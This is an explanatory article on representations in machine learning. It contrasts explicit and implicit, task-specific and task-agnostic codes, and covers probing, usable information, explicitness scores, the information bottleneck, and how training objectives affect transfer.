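# Explicit, task-specific representations and implicit, task-agnostic ones: what each costs in interpretability and transfer

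## What are explicit, implicit, task-specific and task-agnostic representations?

In machine learning, a representation is the set of numbers, or other structure, into which a system turns its input before using it for a task. A robot receives a camera image as several hundred thousand pixel values, and a program can tell very little about the scene directly from them. The encoder is the function, now usually a neural network, that turns the image into a more convenient form. In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent described the aim as finding representations that make it easier to extract useful information when building classifiers or other predictors. Engineers had long pursued that aim by hand, choosing and programming measurements, or features, for each new problem. The review calls this work important but labour-intensive.

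An explicit representation stores information where it can be read off directly. For example, one component might be the height of a cup in centimetres. An implicit representation spreads the information over many components, none of which has a stated meaning. A representation is task-specific if it was designed or trained for a known target, and task-agnostic if its training made no reference to the target it will later serve. Writers often combine the two contrasts and set explicit, task-specific representations against implicit, task-agnostic ones. They have reasons to do this, but the contrasts are independent, and it is easy to attribute a drawback of one to the other.

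### A mug and a laptop

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that carries a coffee mug. The relevant features are how efficiently the robot moves, how it tilts the mug, and how far it stays from the user's possessions, such as an open laptop.

An engineer could supply the robot with two named quantities, the distance from the mug to the laptop and the angle of the mug from vertical. A reading of 12 centimetres and 3 degrees needs no interpretation, and anybody with a ruler and a protractor can check it. The robot also has little left to learn, since a rule for careful carrying only has to combine two numbers. But if the next job is to fill the mug, neither quantity measures how full it is, so the engineer has to supply another one.

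The other option is to pass the camera image through a vision model already trained on many images or videos. *JEPA Dots* (2026), a study of robot control, uses for comparison two encoders from the V-JEPA 2.1 family of video models, which turn each patch of the image into 768 or 1,024 numbers. No one can readily say what any one of these numbers represents. Together they probably encode the distance to the laptop, along with the level of the coffee, the grain of the table and much else that the job does not need.

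Carrying the mug is here the downstream task, the use to which the representation goes after its training has ended. In the *JEPA Dots* comparison the encoder stays frozen: gradients, the corrections by which a neural network learns, do not reach it, and only the policy, the function from representation to robot movement, learns the task. The encoder's outputs are then frozen features. To find out whether they hold the distance to the laptop, a researcher can measure that distance in a few hundred scenes and fit a probe, a small model that predicts it from the features. A linear probe has the form

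d̂ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b,

where z₁ to zₙ are the components of the feature vector, and fitting adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. If the predictions are good on scenes outside the fitting data, the vector holds the distance in a simple form.

Fine-tuning, the alternative to freezing, lets the encoder keep learning on the downstream task. In *DOCK* (2026), a study of object representations for robots, fine-tuning the encoder gave a median displacement error of 15.2 millimetres, compared with 24.0 when the encoder was frozen and only the later parts of the system learned. Fine-tuning makes a task-agnostic encoder partly task-specific, so the label describes the encoder's training history and can change.

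### Four combinations

Crossing the two contrasts gives four cases, and all of them are in use.

| | Task-specific | Task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Keypoints on a mug, picked for one job | A depth map or scene graph that many jobs can share |
| Implicit | The last hidden layer of an image classifier | The output vector of a general self-supervised encoder |

Keypoints are positions on an object that a system tracks. In *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning*, Lips, Moletta and colleagues (2026) taught robots five tasks, including picking up a mug by the rim and putting it on a tray. A person marked three to six points per object on a reference image, placing one near any spot where contact was critical. The choice of points depends on the task. *ATK* (Zhang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice. It starts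 from many candidate points and learns a mask over them together with the policy, minimising the error in predicting an expert's actions plus a penalty on the points it keeps. In the same kitchen scene, hanging up a blanket requires points on the blanket, while placing a pan requires points on the pan and on other objects.

A depth map gives the distance to the visible surface at each pixel. It is as easy to interpret as the mug's angle, but nothing in it is specific to mugs. A scene graph is just as readable, with objects such as "mug" and "table" as its nodes and relations such as "on top of" as its edges. In the experiments of Lips and colleagues, a policy that used depth maps and object masks succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 75% for one that used hand-marked keypoints and 47% for one that learned from ordinary colour images. The gap between 73% and 75% is well within the margin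 of error. The masks are slightly task-specific because they single out objects, but depth maps and masks are still more reusable than keypoints, and they performed no measurably worse on these five tasks.

A classifier is the converse case. A network trained to sort labelled photographs into categories holds a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers just before its final layer. The labels have shaped the whole vector, but none of its components has a name. *Task-Induced Representation Learning* recommends something similar for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Its method uses rewards or demonstrations from earlier tasks to choose which parts of a scene the vector should hold because, the paper argues, unsupervised training cannot tell relevant detail from irrelevant.

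A representation made for one task may still be useful for many others. Researchers found early on that features from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs, worked well for a wide range of other tasks (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *DINOv3*). The paper's own model, also called DINOv3, is an image encoder with seven billion parameters that learned without labels, and it belongs in the last cell of the table. The same frozen network can be used to detect objects and to assign every pixel to a category, with better results on both tasks than specialised, fine-tuned systems.

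### Why the usual pairings are common

Explicit features tend to be task-specific because somebody has to choose them. Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible to list in advance everything a person may care about, so engineers list only what the current task needs. *Generalizable Task Planning through Representation Pretraining* (2022) describes the same problem in robot planners that rely on hand-defined quantities, such as the changing weight of a container during pouring. The learned parts of these planners often worked only for specific tasks or domains. The paper's solution was an implicit space learned from task-agnostic objectives, which makes it a clear example of the usual contrast between explicit, task-specific representations and implicit, task-agnostic ones.

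Task-agnostic representations tend to be implicit for a different reason. Training without a target provides no list of quantities to tie the components to, and the mathematics doesn't provide one either. Suppose an encoder outputs the vector z and a later layer computes the weighted sum w·z. If we rotate z to Rz and the weights to Rw, the result stays the same, because (Rw)·(Rz) = w·z, but each component is now a mixture of the old ones. An objective that depends only on such sums, or on angles and distances between vectors, therefore doesn't determine what single components mean. Details of the architecture can favour some axes over others, but that doesn't give those axes a stated meaning. The same argument applies to the last hidden layer of a classifier, so a known target does not by itself make a representation explicit.

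The literature does not use these terms uniformly, which is reason enough not to define explicit representations as task-specific or implicit ones as task-agnostic. Bobu and colleagues call learning implicit when it maps input end to end to the desired behaviour, and the result is about as task-specific as a representation can be. But in *Generalizable Task Planning through Representation Pretraining*, the implicit space is task-agnostic.

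The line between explicit and implicit representations is not always sharp. *The Treachery of Images* (von Hartz, Chisari and colleagues, 2023) describes a spectrum with compressed images at the implicit end, object poses at the explicit end, and keypoints between them. The researchers first train an encoder to give similar lists of 64 numbers to the same physical point seen from different camera positions, and dissimilar lists to different points. Then they freeze it. A person clicks on the parts that matter for the job in one demonstration image, and the system stores the 64 numbers found at each click. In every new image, the system finds the position whose numbers are closest to each stored list and passes it to the policy. The policy therefore receives a short list of meaningful positions chosen for its task, but they are extracted using an encoder that was not trained for that task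 and whose 64 numbers have no assigned meanings.

### Two senses of "explicit"

In the table, "explicit" means that a component has a stated meaning. Neuroscientists also use the word for information that a simple decoder can read out, whatever the components stand for. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells*, for instance, links the explicit encoding of a stimulus feature to whether a weighted sum of the units' activity estimates it accurately. By that standard, an object's identity is not explicit in the pixels of an image or in the early visual cortex, but it becomes explicit in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing, even though no neuron there has a stated meaning.

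A representation can be explicit in either sense without being explicit in the other. Suppose a robot's task depends on the distance between a mug and a laptop, and its representation consists of the x, y and z coordinates of each. All six numbers have clear meanings, but a linear probe cannot recover the distance, because it is the square root of the sum of three squared differences and no weighted sum of the coordinates equals it. If the laptop is at zero on a line, the distance is the same whether the mug is 20 centimetres to the left or to the right, whereas a weighted sum that grows in one direction shrinks in the other. Conversely, a linear probe may recover the distance accurately from the 768 numbers of a pretrained encoder, even though nobody can name what any of them represents. How simple the decoder must be is partly a matter of convention, and formal measures of explicitness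 differ on it. Bobu and colleagues use linear maps.

A successful probe also doesn't show whether the system uses the information it finds. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, take a representation to be an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because it carries that information. They argue that decodability alone does not establish this role. In brain imaging, for example, decoders read the direction of motion more reliably from the visual area V1 than from the area MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode motion direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. In the mug example, a probe might find the distance to the laptop in the vector while the policy uses something else, such as the brightness of the screen.

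### How self-supervised learning gets its training signal

Many task-agnostic representations now come from self-supervised learning (SSL), which trains a network without human labels. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that SSL gives the network an artificial problem, or pretext task, whose answer is already in the data. Contrastive methods alter an image in two ways, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and train the encoder to give both versions similar vectors while keeping the vectors of different images apart. Masked reconstruction hides part of the image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. Self-distillation trains a network to match the output of a second network, often a slowly updated copy of itself, for another view of the same image, and needs no contrasting images. Feature prediction, which V-JEPA uses, also hides part of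 the input, but trains the network to predict the representation that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the complete input.

The choice among these methods affects what the encoder keeps. *OmniRAS* (2026), which trains V-JEPA models further on surgical video, explains that a network predicting features need not reproduce glints and smoke it could not have inferred, so most of its capacity goes to the arrangement and movement of instruments and anatomy. However, the target changes as the encoder learns, so the training error can fall without the features improving. *OmniRAS* therefore treats probes as essential for monitoring training.

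A related family of models learns by matching images with captions written by people. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that captions rarely mention exact pose or contact, so nothing in training pushes the encoder to represent geometry. Such a model may recognise a mug easily but encode little about its angle. "Task-agnostic" means only that the later task played no part in training, but every training objective still favours some information over the rest.

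### Interpretability, transfer and effort

Interpretability is how easily a person can tell what a representation holds and how a system uses it. Transfer is how well a representation serves tasks other than the one it was trained on. In the mug example, the two named quantities are easy to interpret but transfer badly, while the pretrained vector transfers well but is hard to interpret. This trade-off may not be necessary, since interpretability depends mostly on how a representation stores information and transfer depends mostly on what its training preserved. A depth map, for example, is both readable and reusable, although it contains nothing about colour or about who owns the laptop.

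Representations differ in the human effort they require, as well as in interpretability and transfer. Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred papers and concluded that better-structured representations agree better with what people care about but always take more human work. End-to-end learning needs large and varied task data, while named features and graphs need someone to build and extend them. With self-supervised learning, the user doesn't have to label data, but a designer has to find pretext tasks that bring out the right information. Bobu and colleagues see this as moving the handcrafting from the features to the tasks. Even a compact explicit representation does not remove the need for data. In experiments by Lips and colleagues, the keypoints took at most six marks per object category, but each job still required 50 demonstrations, about an hour of a person's time.

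## How can one measure whether information is explicit?

A photograph of a mug already contains everything that the label "mug" could say about it. An encoder computes its output from the photograph alone, so it can lose information about the label but cannot add any. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality. If X is the photograph, Y the label and t any function, then

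I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, or Shannon information: the average number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. By this measure raw pixels are at least as good as any features computed from them, and nobody would have a reason to train an encoder. The amount of information therefore cannot be what makes a representation explicit.

Mutual information also does not depend on format, because it stays the same under any bijection, a mapping that can be undone exactly. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) points out that a tangled code and a code in which a straight line separates the classes score equally if a bijection links them, even when the classifier that will use the code can only draw straight lines.

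### Linear decodability

The neuroscientists' criterion for explicit information avoids this problem by limiting the decoder to a weighted sum of the measured activity, perhaps followed by a threshold. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) justify this limit in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* on the grounds that a single neuron can carry out this operation. If a linear decoder succeeds, one downstream neuron with connections to enough of the population could read the information directly. The retina's signals carry an object's identity, but a linear decoder can't extract it from them, so it isn't explicit there.

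*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* still uses this criterion. It treats the activity patterns that images of a concept, such as dogs, evoke as a set of points called the concept's manifold. A linear readout can classify concepts accurately only when their manifolds occupy separate regions of activity space.

A linear decoder has one weight for every measured channel, so it can separate a small set of images using details unrelated to their category. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one of a dog. It would work even on retinal signals, because any two different pictures evoke different patterns there. To show that the category is linearly readable, an experimenter has to test the decoder on cats and dogs that were not in its training set. Failure is harder to interpret than success, since the information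 may be present in a format from which no weighted sum can extract it.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the idea of a limited decoder into a general measure. One first chooses a predictive family V, the set of prediction functions that the user of the data can apply. V might contain all linear models, or all neural networks of a certain size. Each function f takes an input x and returns a probability for every possible value y. The predictive V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach:

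H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the predictor receives no input. Predictive V-information is the difference between them:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information measures how much better a predictor restricted to the model family V performs when given X. The family must allow the predictor to ignore its input, which guarantees that V-information is never negative.

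If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon information. If V contains only linear functions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it equals the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains. The R² of a linear probe therefore already measures usable information. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) divides V-information by H_V(Y | ∅) to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and defines explicitness as the average of this ratio over all target quantities.

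Unlike Shannon information, V-information can increase when a function t processes the data X. Suppose a decoder f predicts Y well from t(X). Then applying t followed by f predicts Y equally well from X. If V contains every function, it contains this combined function too, so t cannot have helped. But if V contains only linear functions and t is nonlinear, the combined function usually lies outside V, and applying t beforehand gives the user something they could not have computed. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. The ciphertext has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing until somebody decrypts it. Similarly, image encoders make information about the label easier to use, although they cannot increase its amount.

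V-information needs a target Y, which limits its use when one trains an encoder before knowing the task. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that doesn't need one. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from a dataset, separate from whatever looks random to that observer. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few simple rules update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by running the rules, but a limited one does better by learning the moving shapes that emerge from them, and so learns more structure than the rules contain. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will suit a given downstream task.

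### An example with two bits

The smallest example of information that is present but not linearly readable uses two independent fair bits, a and b. An encoder stores z₁ = a and z₂ = a XOR b, where XOR gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

| a | b | z₁ | z₂ | z₁·z₂ | z₁ + z₂ − 2·z₁·z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
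| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pair (z₁, z₂) determines b, because b is 1 exactly when z₁ and z₂ differ. The code therefore holds one bit of Shannon information about b. A linear probe, however, has to predict b from w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + c. For either value of z₁, b is 1 half the time, and the same is true for z₂. Neither component correlates with b, so the best weights are both zero. The probe then predicts ½ for every input, so the linear V-information about b is zero.

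Adding the product z₁·z₂ as a third component gives the code no new Shannon information, because the first two components determine it. But a linear probe can now recover b without error, since b equals z₁ + z₂ − 2·z₁·z₂, as shown in the last column of the table. The V-information therefore rises from zero to one bit.

The first probe learns nothing if one scores it by squared error or log loss. But if one counts correct answers, the linear rule "predict 1 unless both components are 0" is right in three rows out of four.

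The encoder made b less explicit but a XOR b more explicit. A linear probe can read b but not a XOR b from the original pair (a, b), and a XOR b but not b from (z₁, z₂). Which code is better depends on the bit that the task requires. The three-component code serves both tasks, and every function of two bits is a weighted sum of its components plus a constant. But making every function of n bits linear takes 2ⁿ − 1 components, which is 1,023 for ten bits, so an encoder of practical size has to make some functions more explicit and others less. A linear probe on the full code also has as many free weights as there are possible inputs, so for an arbitrary target it would have to be trained on every input before it could predict them all.

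*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* studied this case in the brain, using a task in which the direction of the reward depended on the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder cannot find that direction from cells that each respond to only one cue, but it can from cells that respond to nonlinear combinations of both. These cells serve the same role as the product z₁·z₂. The review *Neural population coding* describes the general effect, in which nonlinear mixtures raise the dimensionality of a population's activity and so let simple linear decoders extract more kinds of information from it.

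For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello with legal moves. Its input never included the board. The researchers then fitted probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% or more on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network, so the trained network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

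*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. A linear probe for this reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas one for black and white stayed at about 75%. On an occupied square, the colour is the XOR of "mine or yours" and "black's turn or white's turn", so colour was in the position of b. The board was explicit, but in terms of "mine or yours" rather than the black and white that the first probes tested for. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses this information. When they added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change.

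### The loss-capacity curve

A linear score cannot distinguish information that a slightly stronger probe would find from information that only a huge network could extract. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, therefore measure how the error falls as the probe grows. They work with datasets in which the underlying factors, such as an object's colour or the angle of a robot arm, are known. For each factor they train a series of probes of increasing capacity and plot the loss on test data against capacity. The lowest point of this loss-capacity curve shows how much information about the factor the representation holds, which the framework calls informativeness. Explicitness depends on how soon the curve gets there:

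E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)].

A is the area between the curve and its lowest point, κ₁ and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_b is the loss of a baseline that ignores the representation, and ℓ* is the best possible loss. The score is 1 if the weakest probe already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ*, and negative if most of the improvement comes at the higher capacities.

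The two-bit code shows how this score differs from linear V-information. Suppose the weakest probe is linear and the next one can compute a product. The loss for b then drops from the baseline to zero in one step. E is 0.9 if the capacities span ten equal steps and 0.5 if they span only two, while linear V-information is zero in both cases. E therefore depends on the largest probe the experimenter includes. It also has to be read together with informativeness, because a representation that holds no information about a factor has a flat loss curve, so A is zero and E is a perfect 1.

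Eastwood and colleagues compared six representations on MPI3D-Real, a dataset of about a million photographs of a robot arm holding objects, with seven known factors. Two representations were artificial: the true factors with a little noise, and a linear mixture of the true factors. Others came from an ImageNet classifier and from VAEs and β-VAEs, which are networks that compress an image into a few numbers, here ten, and reconstruct it from them. The probes were neural networks, linear classifiers on random nonlinear features (random Fourier features), and random forests (combinations of many decision trees).

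| Representation | Informativeness (network probes) | E, network probes | E, random Fourier features | E, random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy factors | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Linearly mixed factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| VAE | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet features | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

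The linearly mixed factors are explicit in one sense but not the other. A linear probe recovers every factor perfectly, but no component of the mixture represents a single factor. The disentanglement score, which measures whether each component represents only one factor, was just 0.13 with network probes. The factors are harder to recover with a random forest than with a linear probe, because each split in a decision tree uses only one component.

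Raw pixels are the standard example of an implicit code, but with network probes they surprisingly tie with the ImageNet features and beat both compressed codes. This is partly because a linear probe on thousands of pixels has thousands of weights, and the capacity scale counts only parameters beyond those of the linear probe. The scale therefore assigns zero capacity to an already powerful decoder. Eastwood and colleagues also found that changing the capacity scale from logarithmic to linear left the ranking of representations essentially unchanged, except for raw pixels with network probes.

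The framework therefore also includes a size score, the number of true factors divided by the number of components. In a series of autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct data without the extra constraints of a VAE, explicitness stayed between 0.71 and 0.74 for codes of five to ten numbers, then rose to 0.90 for 100 numbers and 0.93 for 500, so an explicit code is harder to obtain when it must also be small. Informativeness had already reached 0.99 at ten numbers, so the additional components mostly made existing information easier to use, as the product did in the two-bit example.

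Across 30 representations, explicitness (E) correlated strongly with average performance on 14 later tasks, at 0.96 for linear probes and 0.88 for shallow random forests. Disentanglement was a much weaker predictor for linear probes. However, the tasks favoured the measure, since half involved predicting weighted sums of the same factors used to compute E, and the other half involved predicting whether a factor was above its median. A task that depended on the XOR of two factors might have given a different result. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that a representation that is easy to use for predicting the factors need not be easy to use for other targets, and they leave the trade-off between "explicit but task-specific" and "implicit but task-agnostic" representations to future work.

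### Explicit for which decoder?

Almost any information counts as explicit if the decoder is allowed to be specialised enough. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the retina. A decoder that extracts object identity from retinal signals certainly exists, since the rest of the person's visual system does this. The retina's format is therefore usable for its owner and perhaps for nobody else, much as an encrypted file is readable only to those with the key. The paper concludes that whether a format is usable always depends on assumptions about what the decoder can do.

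They also question whether linear decoding is the right assumption for brains. It may be too strict, because single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations. But it may also be too lenient, because a linear decoder can draw on the whole population, while a neuron receives connections from only a small part of it. For example, rotating the code can spread a quantity from a few cells over thousands, so that an unrestricted linear decoder can still read it but no single neuron can.

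The choice of probe can reverse a comparison. Hsu and colleagues tested an autoencoder that restricts each component to a small set of learned values. On MPI3D, its explicitness measured with a linear probe was 0.63, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder. With random forests, the restricted version scored slightly higher, 0.85 compared with 0.83. Both rankings are valid, since the first applies when a linear model will use the code and the second when a random forest will.

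One can say whether a representation contains information about a quantity without naming a decoder. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formally distinguishes this property, encoding, from decodability. A representation encodes a quantity if their mutual information exceeds some positive threshold. Decodability also requires a family of readout functions, a loss and a tolerance for error. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that a claim of linear representation has to specify the model, the layer, the exact feature and the data. Othello-GPT shows why the exact feature matters. An explicitness score has no definite meaning without its probe class, and even with the probe class it applies only to the target and data used to produce it.

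A stronger probe does not remove the dependence, because it may learn the task by itself. Lee and colleagues review several safeguards. Control tasks test how well the same probe can learn arbitrary labels, which shows how much of its success comes from its own capacity. Other methods report the probe's complexity alongside its accuracy, or measure how much data it needs to become accurate. The Othello experiments used an untrained network as a similar check. The nonlinear probe failed on it, so the probe could not have been working out the board from the moves by itself.

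A probe should resemble the system that will use the representation. If a robot's policy is a single linear layer, a linear probe gives a fair estimate of what information the policy can use. If the policy has several layers, it can compute products such as z₁·z₂, so a linear probe will underestimate what it can extract. Ranking self-supervised encoders by the accuracy of a linear probe compares them at only one point on the loss-capacity curve, and Eastwood and colleagues suggest comparing the whole curve.

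## What is lost when a representation is trained for one target?

An encoder of practical size cannot make everything about its input easy to read, and training it for a single target determines which information gets priority. A transcript of a speech, for example, takes up far less space than the recording and keeps every word, but it leaves out the speaker's voice. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses this example to define relevant information as whatever a signal reveals about a second variable, which somebody has to choose. The voice is irrelevant if that variable is the text, but if it is the speaker's identity, the voice matters and most of the text does not.

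### The information bottleneck

Call the input X, the target Y and the representation T. The ideal T keeps what predicts Y and drops the rest. Tishby and colleagues find it by minimising

I(T; X) − β·I(T; Y).

The first term counts the bits that T keeps about the input, the second counts the bits it keeps about the target, and β sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping to gain one bit about the target. At β = 0, the best solution gives every input the same code. As β grows, the code becomes more detailed.

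In the solution, the probability that an input x receives the code t is proportional to

p(t)·exp(−β·D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The input enters this formula only through p(y|x), the probabilities it implies for the target. Two inputs that imply the same probabilities therefore get the same codes, however different they look. If the target is the type of vehicle, a red convertible and a blue one become interchangeable.

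With 1,000 equally likely classes, as in the usual ImageNet task, a label carries log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. A representation that keeps only the label loses all the differences between images of the same class. Suppose the downstream task is to recognise 196 equally common models of car, which takes about 7.6 bits, and ten of the original classes are types of car. The representation then provides at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A classifier that receives one of ten labels can give at most ten different answers, so it can be right on at most 10 of the 196 models, or about 5% of the photographs, however much downstream training data it has.

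Ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalize I(T; X), so a network has no obvious reason to reach this ideal. Some researchers proposed that deep networks compress their inputs this way anyway, but *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites later work arguing that the supporting results were specific to their set-up. The bottleneck describes what a network could discard for a given target, but experiments are needed to determine what networks actually discard.

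### Class separation and neural collapse

One way to investigate it is to measure how tightly the features of each class cluster. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, define class separation as

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total,

where d_within is the average distance between two images of the same class and d_total the average distance between any two images. Distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors. R² is 0 if images of one class are as spread out as images in general, and 1 if all images of a class point in the same direction.

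Neural collapse is the extreme case. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets, continuing long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In the last layer before the classifier, the features of each class shrank towards their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(C − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and almost a right angle for 1,000. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with these means, so the classifier came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

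Complete collapse would remove both the differences within a class and the similarities between classes, so a husky would be as far from a malamute as from a teapot. But the layer would be unusually easy to describe, with one point per class, and Papyan and colleagues count interpretability among the benefits, along with better test accuracy and robustness. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on test images and transfer tasks.

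Large networks also tend to stop well short of this limit. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is around 0.0001 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but above 1 on a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also notes that collapse may not occur in standard training. People mostly reuse networks trained on large datasets, so whether partial collapse harms transfer matters more than whether full collapse does.

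### Nine objectives, one dataset

Kornblith and colleagues tested this by changing only the training objective, comparing nine in all. The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, which converts the network's class scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Seven others were variations on it. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1, dropout randomly zeroes features during training, and two others add a penalty, one on large final-layer weights and the other on large scores. Logit normalisation fixes the overall size of the scores, cosine softmax uses only the angle between the features and each class's weight vector, and sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The last objective was the squared error between the scores and fixed target values.

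For each objective, they trained eight ResNet-50 networks, a standard image classifier at the time, on ImageNet. They froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer for each of eight other datasets, covering food, cars, birds, pets, flowers, scenes and two collections of small everyday images. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the objectives in order of class separation.

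| Objective | Class separation (R²) | ImageNet | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Average of eight, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.517 | 77.8 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
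| Final-layer weight penalty | 0.572 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Score penalty | 0.601 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9% but cut accuracy on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, from 60.3% to 36.7%. Across the nine training objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer performance was −0.93. Results were similar for Inception v3, a network with a different design, where cosine softmax lowered Stanford Cars accuracy from 64.4% to 38.0%.

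Squared error is an exception to the link between separation and ImageNet accuracy. It produced by far the most separated classes and the worst transfer, yet it did not significantly beat plain softmax on ImageNet. Its 15.3% on cars is still above the 5% ceiling in the label-only code example, so even these features probably held more than the label.

The nine objectives differ in many ways besides class separation, so the correlation alone doesn't show that separation reduces transfer. A second experiment varied only the temperature of cosine softmax, the number by which the loss divides each cosine. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so at a high temperature the scores stay small, and the network can assign a high probability to the right class only by pulling each image closer to its class vector. At a temperature of 0.01, class separation was 0.236, ImageNet accuracy 74.9% and accuracy on cars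 62.9%. At 0.04, the figures were 0.562, 77.6% and 45.1%. At 0.08, separation rose to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell to 25.7%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%.

Performance on the pets dataset hardly fell, probably because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so it was not really a new task. Kornblith and colleagues also discarded the original classifiers and relearned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 images that the networks had not seen. The softmax features did worst in this test, and more separated features did substantially better. The alternative objectives also usually did slightly better on unusual images of the original classes, such as sketches. Strong class separation therefore did harm when the classes changed, but little when only the images did.

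Accuracy can improve without this loss. Stronger data augmentation, which trains the network on more heavily altered copies of its images, improved ImageNet accuracy with little change in class separation.

### Which layers lose the information?

Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between the objectives. The averages lie between 85.1% and 86.4%, and much of that gap comes from the scene dataset, where cosine softmax reached 56.9% and plain softmax 63.4%. On cars, the squared-error networks rose from 15.3% when frozen to 91.4% after fine-tuning, about the same as softmax at 91.3%. This suggests that most of each network remained a good starting point, but it doesn't prove that the frozen networks already held the missing information, because fine-tuning uses thousands of labelled car photographs.

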